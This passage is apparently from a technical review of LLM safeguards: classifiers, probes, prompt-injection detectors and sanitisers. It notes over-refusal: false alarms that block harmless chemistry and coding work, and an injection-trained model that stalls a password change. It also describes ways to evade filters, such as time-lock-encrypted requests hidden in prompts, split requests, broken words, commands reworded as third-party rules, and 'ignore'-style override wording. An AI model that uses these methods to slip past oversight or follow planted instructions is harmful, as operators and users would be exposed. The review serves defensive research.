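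These tricks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues are worried by the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then the answer in batches of tokens, each time using the full conversation as context. The input classifier from the old design could do this without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so checking answers with it increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%.

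To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first check all traffic with a classifier that needs less computing time, which passes about 10% of it to the stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not block the user, so the first stage can be deliberately oversensitive.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not set it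 off. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The combination catches more than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack all four designs. They define a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with answers that score at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

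| Design | Attack queries | Serious holes | Computing cost compared with the two-classifier design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the first and last designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the last would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since the designs protected different models and the target questions changed.

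Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute and a refusal rate 87% lower than the original's 0.38% from 2025. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own two-classifier system.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. One refusal in 2,000 queries would hardly bother most people, but the refusals are not evenly spread. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist may therefore be refused much more often than the average user.

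No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final design. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also reported universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### False alarms in Claude Fable 5

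Anthropic used classifiers much more broadly on Fable 5. At launch they covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice, so a false alarm was less disruptive than a refusal would have been. Anthropic says this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% because a session can contain many queries, but the broader coverage probably explains much of the difference.

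Some of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, so that a weak jailbreak will unlock only those requests. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

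Such interruptions were one reason users of a company that routes requests between AI models wanted to rely less on Claude, according to the company's founder in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Later releases interrupted users less often. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company had begun to allow searches for vulnerabilities. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 55% in all blocks, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. A classifier can block less because it is more accurate or because its rules are looser, so these percentages do not measure accuracy alone.

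Better classifiers still cannot establish who the user is. Anthropic now handles this outside the conversation, by letting security and life-science organisations apply for access with fewer restrictions. A single conversation may also be too short to reveal an attack. Some testers of the 2025 prototype split harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, and someone could ask for each part in a separate conversation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. This gives the company more context, but customers must let it store their data. Anthropic has since made exceptions for eligible business customers and is developing a version that keeps the data in storage they control.

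### Prompts that a weaker filter cannot judge

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether an efficient prompt filter is always possible, and prove that it is not. Let *G* be any program that generates innocent prompts, provided that it can produce a great many different ones. Then there is an attacker's program *G*′, which takes about as long to run, and a language model *M*′ with these properties:

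- Prompts from *G*′ can make *M*′ produce harmful output.
- If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than *M*′ can distinguish prompts from *G*′ from those from *G*.

A filter that lets the innocent prompts through must therefore let the attacker's through almost as often.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. The one that Ball and colleagues use depends on the function

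*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can calculate the result by starting with *r* and squaring *t* times. The cryptographic assumption is that nobody can do it much faster without knowing the primes, even with many computers working in parallel. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to shrink the exponent. If *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications for a number of typical size.

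The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model picks each token partly at random, so *G*′ can use the hidden data in place of the random numbers. Because that data looks random, the prompt reads like any other from *G*. *M*′ recovers the hidden data from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter could also recover the hidden data, but it cannot solve the puzzle in the time available.

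Intuitively, a filter much weaker than the model cannot judge everything the model can understand. Reconstruction attacks are a mild practical example, since the harmful question becomes obvious only after someone puts the pieces together. An operator could use a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that it would then make more sense to use the filter as the model, and that someone would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

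They extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, as sanitisers do. An attack can survive rewriting if its hidden data is robust to the kinds of edit the filter makes, as a good watermark is. A filter that rewrites more drastically could still stop the attack, but with a greater risk of changing what the user asked for. Another of their theorems concerns filters on the answer, but it applies where harm is itself hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan with damaging consequences.

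The theorem proves that such hard cases exist, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary traffic or how often a filter would fail on real attackers' prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that *M*′ may behave in a contrived way, since it searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, but reply that contrived weaknesses have later turned into real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but a filter can still be useful against people who cannot build such a prompt or have no model that would decode it.

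The result also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ reads the model's activations once the model has begun processing the prompt. If the model decrypted a hidden request, its activations might contain some trace of that request. The theorem does not rule out detecting the request this way, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test it.

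## Prompt injection detectors that block a whole document

Developers commonly check emails, web pages and other fetched content with a detector, which passes or blocks the whole text. Most detectors are fast because they are far smaller than the agent's own model.

### From a score to a decision

Many detectors are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that classifies text but cannot generate it. Developers train it on thousands of examples labelled as attacks or harmless so that it can score new text between 0 and 1. The application blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector of this kind on 27,093 prompts. Their detector reads at most 512 tokens at once, so an application has to check a longer page in pieces or leave part of it unchecked.

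When the detector flags a document, the application withholds it from the agent or ends the agent's turn. Both often have much the same effect, because an agent asked to pay a bill, for example, cannot do so without seeing the bill.

The threshold for blocking a document determines which mistakes the detector makes. Suppose a genuine bill scores 0.60 because it asks for money by a deadline, and a disguised attack scores 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.7 lets both through. Only a threshold between the two scores blocks the attack and lets the bill through. If the bill had scored higher than the attack, no threshold could do both.

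Shire and Kim chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a set of examples kept out of training. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real, with recall *R*, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Five copies of the same DeBERTa detector, trained identically except for the random seed, had best thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. A threshold that suits one copy may therefore be badly wrong for another.

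Shire and Kim then tried the full range of thresholds on three detectors they had trained. They wanted an F1 of at least 0.95 and false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks or discuss security. No threshold met both targets. At best, the detectors flagged 22.6% to 27.7% of the harmless prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim picked these prompts to be difficult, so the rates do not predict false alarms in ordinary traffic.

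### What blocking costs an agent

Two studies measured what happens when a detector checks everything an agent's tools return. Das and colleagues used Sentinel, which Dror Ivry and Oran Nahum published in 2025. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used Protect AI's detector, a version of DeBERTa-v3. The last two columns show the figure without the detector first.

| Study | Detector | Test suite | Agent's model | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
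|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Sentinel | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 69.1% / 7.2% | 34.7% / 0% |
| Das and colleagues | Sentinel | AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88.7% / 8.2% | 5.0% / 0% |
| Das and colleagues | Sentinel | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% / 9.3% | 16.0% / 0% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Protect AI | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 83.0% / 41.5% | 57.7% / 8.0% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Protect AI | τ-bench | GPT-4o | 51.7% / 6.9% | 56.1% / 0% |

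The undefended GPT-4o agents also scored differently in the two AgentDojo evaluations, so the results are not a clean comparison of the detectors. Part of the difference in scores arises because Bhagwatkar and colleagues weighted AgentDojo's four settings equally, while Das and colleagues weighted every task equally. But averaging cannot explain why one agent still completed two-fifths of its tasks and the other almost none. With Sentinel, GPT-4o completed a quarter of the banking tasks and none of the travel tasks.

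Protect AI's detector did less damage in some tests, but on τ-bench, which simulates long conversations with customers, it disrupted ordinary work about as much as Sentinel did on AgentDojo. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sentinel stopped the 5% of attacks that would have succeeded, but it also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 80 percentage points, which few operators would accept.

An agent reads several tool outputs during a task, and a false alarm on any one of them can end the task. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of outputs and a task needs five, the agent can finish only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its tasks. A false-alarm rate measured on single texts therefore understates the harm to an agent.

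Correct alarms can also stop useful work. On Agent Security Bench, another test suite, the Sentinel detector reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed only from 93% to 90% when there were no attacks. When there were attacks, the agent completed 94% of tasks without the detector and none with it. Someone who only wants to disrupt the agent could plant text that sets off the alarm.

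### Attacks that detectors miss

In tests by Das and colleagues on BIPIA, which places varied malicious instructions in realistic documents, Sentinel reduced the overall attack success rate from 57.1% to 40.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from email:

| Task | No defence | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | 68.5% | 6.5% |
| Questions about tables | 63.0% | 56.0% |
| News summaries | 61.5% | 63.0% |
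| Questions about code | 35.5% | 37.5% |

Sentinel looks very effective when tested only on email. It also did well on the "enhanced" attacks in the InjecAgent suite, cutting their success rate against GPT-4 from 46.4% to 0.9%. Those attacks all begin with the same stock phrase, which makes them easy for a detector to learn.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, Meta's detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections (35%) and none of the 108 false-data attacks. But GPT-5.2 followed only about two of the 935 injections without any added defence, so nearly all the attacks the detector caught would have failed against that model anyway.

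### A million documents

When attacks are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its correct detections. Suppose an application reads a million documents, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would flag 95 malicious documents and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
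| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if a share *π* of documents is malicious, the detector's recall is *R* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real is

*πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Better recall hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 0.99%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one harmless document in 10,500.

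A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts hides this problem. The same detector has an F1 of 0.97 on such a set but 0.02 on the million documents. Shire and Kim's main test set is 53% attacks, which is one reason they report false alarms separately.

The rate of one malicious document in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate varies widely. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly one injection for every 78,000 web addresses they searched, which is a lower bound. A company that attackers specifically target could face a much higher rate.

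The effect of false alarms matters as much as their number. If an alarm only sends the document to a slower and more accurate check, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, about 10,000 extra checks per million documents may be acceptable. If an alarm ends the agent's turn, the application interrupts 9,999 harmless tasks to stop 95 attacks, some of which would have failed anyway.

### Trigger words and over-defence

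Many false alarms come from words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "cancel". A detector trained on such attacks may learn to react to the words themselves, which researchers call over-defence. It may then block a customer's request to cancel an order.

NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts containing such trigger words, so any prompt a detector flags is a false positive. Its developers released it with a detector called PIGuard, originally named InjecGuard. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that PIGuard's developers generated harmless training examples using the words that had misled the detector, so that it would learn to classify prompts by intent.

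*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran NotInject on guardrails, which are classifiers for unsafe content in general. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on prompts with three. On prompts with three, Qwen3Guard reached 3.5% and WildGuard 2.7%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms. A classifier that never flags anything would also get a perfect score on NotInject, so such a score is informative only alongside the share of attacks caught.

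Shire and Kim found a limit to PIGuard's general approach. Their test set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts contains 600 they wrote and 872 from public collections, about security and related subjects. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on the main test set but flagged about a third of the public prompts. They retrained two detectors with extra harmless examples that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Adding more such examples did not solve the problem. The detectors may have learned what the researchers' harmless examples looked like rather than what makes a text harmless. Shire and Kim did not test whether extra examples from the public collections would work better.

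Some texts cannot be classified correctly without knowing which agent will read them. A security agent may need to analyse an attack prompt that a travel agent should never act on. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that PIGuard judges text without considering the particular agent's purpose. Their system writes a profile of each agent from its organisation's policies, its role and its developer's configuration. The profile lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools and data, and anything it must not do.

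Copty and colleagues tested the profile on 887 examples for 35 agents. A classifier had to label each example as benign, out of scope, abusive (deliberately misusing the agent for another purpose) or malicious. Its average F1 across the four labels was 45% with the agent's raw configuration and 79% with the profile. Half of that gain came from out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%. Those requests are not attacks, so the average is a better measure of how well the classifier helps keep an agent to its job than of how well it catches injections.

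### Reading the model's internal states

Other detectors, like the probe in Anthropic's classifiers, read the activations of the agent's own model. AEGIS, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, designed to reduce false alarms, looks for activations typical of instructions. It compares texts that contain instructions with texts that contain only information, and calculates a direction *w* that separates them:

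*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average activations for texts with and without instructions. Σ measures how much activations vary among the instruction texts, and its inverse gives less weight to variation that comes only from wording. AEGIS does this at several layers of the model, which are successive stages of its processing, and sets each layer's threshold so that the layer flags only a chosen share *β* of harmless texts. In one version, each layer then votes, and AEGIS raises an alarm if at least *k* of *L* layers agree. If the layers made mistakes independently, the false-alarm rate would be at most

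exp(−2*L*(*k*/*L* − *β*)²)

With seven layers, four votes and a *β* of 10%, this limit is 4.5%. But each layer works on the previous layer's output, so the layers are likely to share mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may not hold.

AEGIS was compared with ten other detectors on short texts from seven language tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection. The table shows five of those ten. The last two columns give the share of attacks missed when the attacker only added an instruction, and when the attacker also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

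| Detector | What it examines | False alarms | Missed, plain instruction | Missed, with "ignore" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI (2023 version) | Text | 0.6% | 99.5% | 62.0% |
| PIGuard, as InjecGuard | Text | 2.4% | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | Text | 92.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Internal states | 38.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PIShield | Internal states | 81.7% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
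| AEGIS | Internal states | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

PIGuard raised few false alarms but missed most attacks that lacked the usual wording, so it still seems to depend heavily on typical phrases. Prompt Guard caught every attack, but only because it flagged nearly every input.

AEGIS has by far the best balance here, but the paper gives its false-alarm rate as 2.9% in the results table and 0.29% in the text. The reported accuracy of about 98.5% is consistent only with 2.9%. At that rate, AEGIS would raise about 29,000 false alarms in the million documents. The comparison also favours AEGIS because its training examples included plain attacks. AEGIS looks for instructions, so it might also flag the useful ones that agents often find on web pages. The seven language tasks do not test for this.

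Attention Tracker and PIShield look much better when the test does not depend on a threshold. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted five methods to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and ran each on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts per model. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Each cell below gives the AUROC for attacks that the model followed, then for attacks that it did not.

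| Method | What it measures | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | How far the model's attention moves from the user's instruction to other text | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs, just before the answer, that the model has met an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Whether the model represents untrusted text like a system instruction | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
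| J-lens | Concepts related to attacks that the model could put into words | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| PIShield | Signs of an injection at the last token of the prompt | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at finding attacks that failed, while the other three detectors were better at finding attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and so reject, whereas a subtle one leaves less trace of recognition but influences the answer more. They caution that the successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or source. A separate study they cite supports the distinction: its detector identified injections perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which would succeed, while one trained on successful attacks scored 0.953.

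Attacks that succeed matter most to an operator, which favours Attention Tracker. But an AUROC of 0.949 is still far from accurate enough for a million mostly harmless documents. Methods that read internal states also need access to the model's activations, so an operator who uses a commercial model through its provider's interface cannot run them. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks until the models followed them, but did not revise any to evade the detectors. High scores in earlier studies have also turned out to depend on accidental clues, such as a text's length or the dataset it came from.

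## CommandSans: deleting only the instructions addressed to an AI

CommandSans, which Das and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich and the security company Snyk, deletes only the instructions to an AI from a text and passes on the rest, so the agent doesn't lose a whole email because one sentence was flagged. It classifies each token by whether it belongs to such an instruction and deletes those that do, even if the instruction is harmless. Das and colleagues consider maliciousness a poorly defined thing for a classifier to learn because it depends on context, so they rely instead on the computer security principle that data should not contain executable instructions.

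### Labelling and training

Das and colleagues took 2,000 examples from each of two public collections: BFCL, which tests whether models call tools correctly, and OpenOrca, a large set of tasks with model-written answers. GPT-4 then tagged the instructions addressed to an AI. The labelling guidelines cover commands, questions, polite requests, rules for an assistant's behaviour and directions for using tools, but exclude sentences clearly meant for a person, quoted examples of prompts and general discussion of tasks. The researchers checked 100 examples from each labelling run and found mistakes in fewer than 5% on average.

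In one example, an email asks a man called John to post his application and make a payment to the sender's bank account. GPT-4 leaves both requests untagged because they are for John, but it tags a note in the same email that tells his email assistant to send a summary of his bank statements to a stranger. Because the method needs only examples of instructions, and not of attacks, CommandSans could use ordinary training data, which is much easier to collect than realistic injections.

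They used the labels to train XLM-RoBERTa, a language model with 279 million parameters that can classify tokens but does not generate text. Training minimises

−Σᵢ *w*(*y*ᵢ) log *p*(*y*ᵢ | text)

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if token *i* belongs to an instruction to an AI and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The weight *w* is larger for the rarer label. Without it, the model could do well by hardly ever tagging anything. Longer texts go through the model in overlapping windows of 512 tokens.

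Using GPT-4 for the deleting as well as the labelling would be risky, because a model that follows instructions may follow the attacker's. Das and colleagues demonstrated this with an email that told any reader looking for instructions to skip the text between certain tags, and GPT-4 returned the email without marking the attack. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) found that a model asked to paraphrase poisoned text carried out the injected task in 82.7% of cases. An attacker can still mislead a small tagger with unusual wording but cannot give it a new task.

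The basic version of CommandSans was trained only on the 4,000 harmless examples. The extended version was also trained on about 5,000 synthetic tool outputs containing injections, and on text with random characters and HTML tags scattered through it. Das and colleagues report the same size for both versions, but their comparison of training runs lists the basic one as a larger XLM-RoBERTa model.

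### Results on the test suites

On AgentDojo, the extended version reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%.

| Agent's model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 74.2% | 63.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | Extended | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 88.7% | 82.1% | 5.0% |
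| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Basic | 84.5% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Extended | 84.5% | 79.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 79.4% | 64.6% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 68.0% | 63.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Extended | 74.2% | 59.0% | 0.8% |

Das and colleagues report no significant loss of utility. With the extended version and no attacks, GPT-4o completed eight more of the 97 tasks than it did undefended, while Claude completed four fewer and Gemini five fewer. Deleting text is unlikely to make an agent better at ordinary work, so GPT-4o's gain is probably mostly chance, and the two losses may be too. The results rule out a drop anywhere near as severe as the one the Sentinel detector caused on the same tasks, but not a loss of a few percentage points.

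GPT-4o's average improvement also did not extend to the travel agency. The extended version cut attack success from 22.5% to 1.1% in the office workspace, from 62.5% to 2.1% at the bank and from 92.4% to 7.6% in Slack. At the travel agency, attack success stayed at 11.4%, and utility under attack fell from 64.3% to 46.4%. With the basic version, attack success there nearly doubled, to 22.1%. Claude and Gemini showed no such increase, so the cause may be how GPT-4o handled the remaining text.

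To test whether looking for instructions works better than looking for malicious text, Das and colleagues trained a similar tagger to find malicious text. It reduced attack success against GPT-4o, but only to 21.9%, and made no difference for Claude. This supports their approach, but the comparison isn't clean because the second tagger learned from different data, in which every token of a malicious text was labelled malicious.

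AgentDojo is also a slightly easy test for CommandSans, because Das and colleagues monitored their models on agent records from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench during development, and an example in GPT-4's guidelines contains AgentDojo's stock attack. They do not report using BIPIA in either way. The table shows attack success rates on BIPIA with GPT-4o.

| Task | No defence | Basic | Extended |
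|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | 68.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| News summaries | 61.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Questions about tables | 63.0% | 11.0% | 45.0% |
| Questions about code | 35.5% | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| Overall | 57.1% | 13.8% | 26.5% |

The extended version did better than the basic one on AgentDojo but let through almost twice as many attacks on BIPIA. It also did better on InjecAgent's enhanced attacks, where the basic version cut the success rate against GPT-4 from 46.4% to 29.1% and the extended version cut it to 4.6%. An operator who chose a version based on one suite's results could easily pick the wrong one for their own traffic.

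Das and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on tables and code to training data that did not match such text closely. When they read the results for code, they also found that the tagger had neutralised the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. A tool that deletes only instructions would not remove this code, because the code is part of the data.

The SEP test suite hides an unrelated question or command in ordinary text. It also includes each text as it was before the injection, so the cleaned text can be compared with the original. On SEP, the extended version reduced the attack success rate from 68.3% to 5.7%, and 82% of the cleaned texts matched the original exactly. In the other 18%, the tagger deleted too much or too little.

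### Attempts by expert testers

Das and colleagues also invited experts to try to get past the basic version, which protected an agent that could read, search and send emails. The experts had the agent's source code and knew how the defence worked, but did not have the tagger's weights. They could place one email in the inbox. The user then asked for a summary of emails about a certain bank, and the experts tried to make the agent forward the summary to a given address or send a malicious message the researchers had specified. After each attempt, the experts saw which words the tagger had deleted, so they could revise their text.

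The testers made 360 submissions. About 2.8% of the attacks succeeded against CommandSans, compared with 34.4% with no defence. Most of the successful attacks relied on punctuation inside key words. The agent's model could still interpret these words, but the tagger received unfamiliar fragments. The extended version's training data includes random characters to counter this trick, and 1.7% of the attacks succeeded against that version.

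Das and colleagues say the extended version stops all the earlier attacks that used broken words, which should leave one success in 360. But 1.7% of 360 is about six, and they do not explain the difference. They also trained the extended version after the challenge, so the testers had no chance to revise their attacks against it.

The remaining attack got past both versions. One tester reworded the command as a rule for third parties, so that the email seemed to report a duty the agent already had. The success rate was only one in 360 because few testers thought of this, and the attack could work more often if others copied it. Das and colleagues accept this as a limit of looking for instructions. A model can act on a rule, a policy or a status report, and a tagger that learned to recognise all of these as instructions would delete much of an ordinary business email. The false data that Choi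 and colleagues tested contains no instruction at all.

### Whether ignoring context is a strength

Das and colleagues describe CommandSans as context-agnostic, meaning that the tagger receives only the tool output and not the user's request. An application can therefore clean a document once and reuse the result for every user, and the operator does not have to adjust the tagger for each kind of task.

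Distinguishing instructions to people from instructions to machines works well for the emailed bill until someone tampers with the email. "Please pay 98.70 to this account by Friday" is a request to the customer, so the tagger should keep it. In the AgentDojo tests without attacks, GPT-4o with the basic version completed all the banking tasks, including the one with the bill. But a fraudster can also write to the customer. An added sentence that politely asks the reader to pay a second account resembles the payment request to John, which GPT-4 left untagged.

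An email addressed to a person used to be safe from this kind of confusion because that person decided how to respond. Once the user tells an assistant to deal with the email, the assistant acts on requests written for the user. CommandSans therefore protects against attacks that address the AI, as most in the test suites do, but much less against ordinary fraud, which addresses the user.

CommandSans may also delete legitimate text. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a sanitiser for professional documents, suggests that a tagger without context might mistake "shall" in a contract for a command to an AI. The paper does not test this hypothesis, and GPT-4's guidelines do exclude sentences meant for people.

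### Instructions that the task needs

Better evidence comes from a sanitiser that does not ask who an instruction is for. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, deliberately tell a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to do anything the document asks. They let it produce a single token and measure its attention, the weight that the model gives each earlier token when choosing the next one. Attention comes from many "heads" in each layer of the model. For token *k*, the score is

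*s*ₖ = max over layers *l* of (1/*H*) Σₕ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*)

where *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) is the attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives the token, and *H* is the number of heads per layer. PISanitizer smooths the scores, groups nearby peaks and deletes the highest-scoring group if it passes a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case the document contains several attacks. Attackers face a dilemma, because the more strongly an instruction compels a model, the more attention it should attract.

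On long documents, attack success fell to 4% or less in the main tests, and PISanitizer deleted less than one token on average from clean documents. Attacks revised to avoid attention also succeeded at most 4% of the time. This design worked better when it ignored the user's task. When Geng and colleagues gave the small model the user's question instead of the order to obey everything, the score for correct answers on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42, because the model paid attention to the facts that answered the question and PISanitizer deleted them.

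On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, PISanitizer reduced attack success from 48% to 3%, but also reduced benign utility from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 cases in which PISanitizer had harmed the agent's work. In 11 of them, the tool output contained harmless instructions that the task needed. One was a request to pay an amount by bank transfer to a given account, the kind of sentence that CommandSans is meant to keep. Distinguishing instructions addressed to people from those addressed to an AI therefore seems to save useful text.

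Li and colleagues object that AgentDojo contains few instructions that the agent must follow. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, whereas every task in AgentDyn does. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) also point out in *RAISED* that tool outputs "may legitimately contain instructions", such as a message telling the agent to confirm a change with a code from the inbox.

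Models trained to resist injections can make a similar mistake without deleting anything. In one example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The original model fetches the verification code and completes the change. A model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code.

They measured the loss of utility on Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, with an existing training method, SecAlign++, and their own method, RAISED. In RAISED, the model writes practice tasks that it can finish only by following a tool's guidance. It then trains on inputs that contain an injection, learning to make the same predictions that a frozen copy of itself makes without the injection. Each table cell gives benign utility, then the attack success rate.

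| Training | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% / 39.5% | 61.7% / 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% / 1.1% | 45.6% / 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% / 1.0% | 60.0% / 1.6% |

SecAlign++ lost 7 percentage points of benign utility on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, so a test suite with few useful instructions can miss much of the utility a defence loses. RAISED shows that this loss is avoidable, at least against fixed attacks, but Dhouib and colleagues did not test it against attacks revised to defeat it.

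These results make the utility figures for CommandSans less reassuring. In a later summary, Das and colleagues acknowledge that deleting every instruction to an AI "may appear restrictive", but say it did no harm in their experiments. None of the five suites they used was designed to measure this kind of harm. Under its guidelines, GPT-4 must also tag directions for using tools, including formats and parameters. An instruction in an error message to retry with the date in another format could well qualify, and without it the agent may repeat its mistake. The tagger might also delete notes written for a software project's own coding agents. Nakibly and Babo found 101 such notes in hidden text on GitHub.

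Geng and colleagues suggest using a sanitiser to locate instructions, then asking a person or checking a security policy before the agent acts on them. The agent could then still pay a genuine bill, but it would interrupt the user for payments and similar actions.

### Other ways of locating the words

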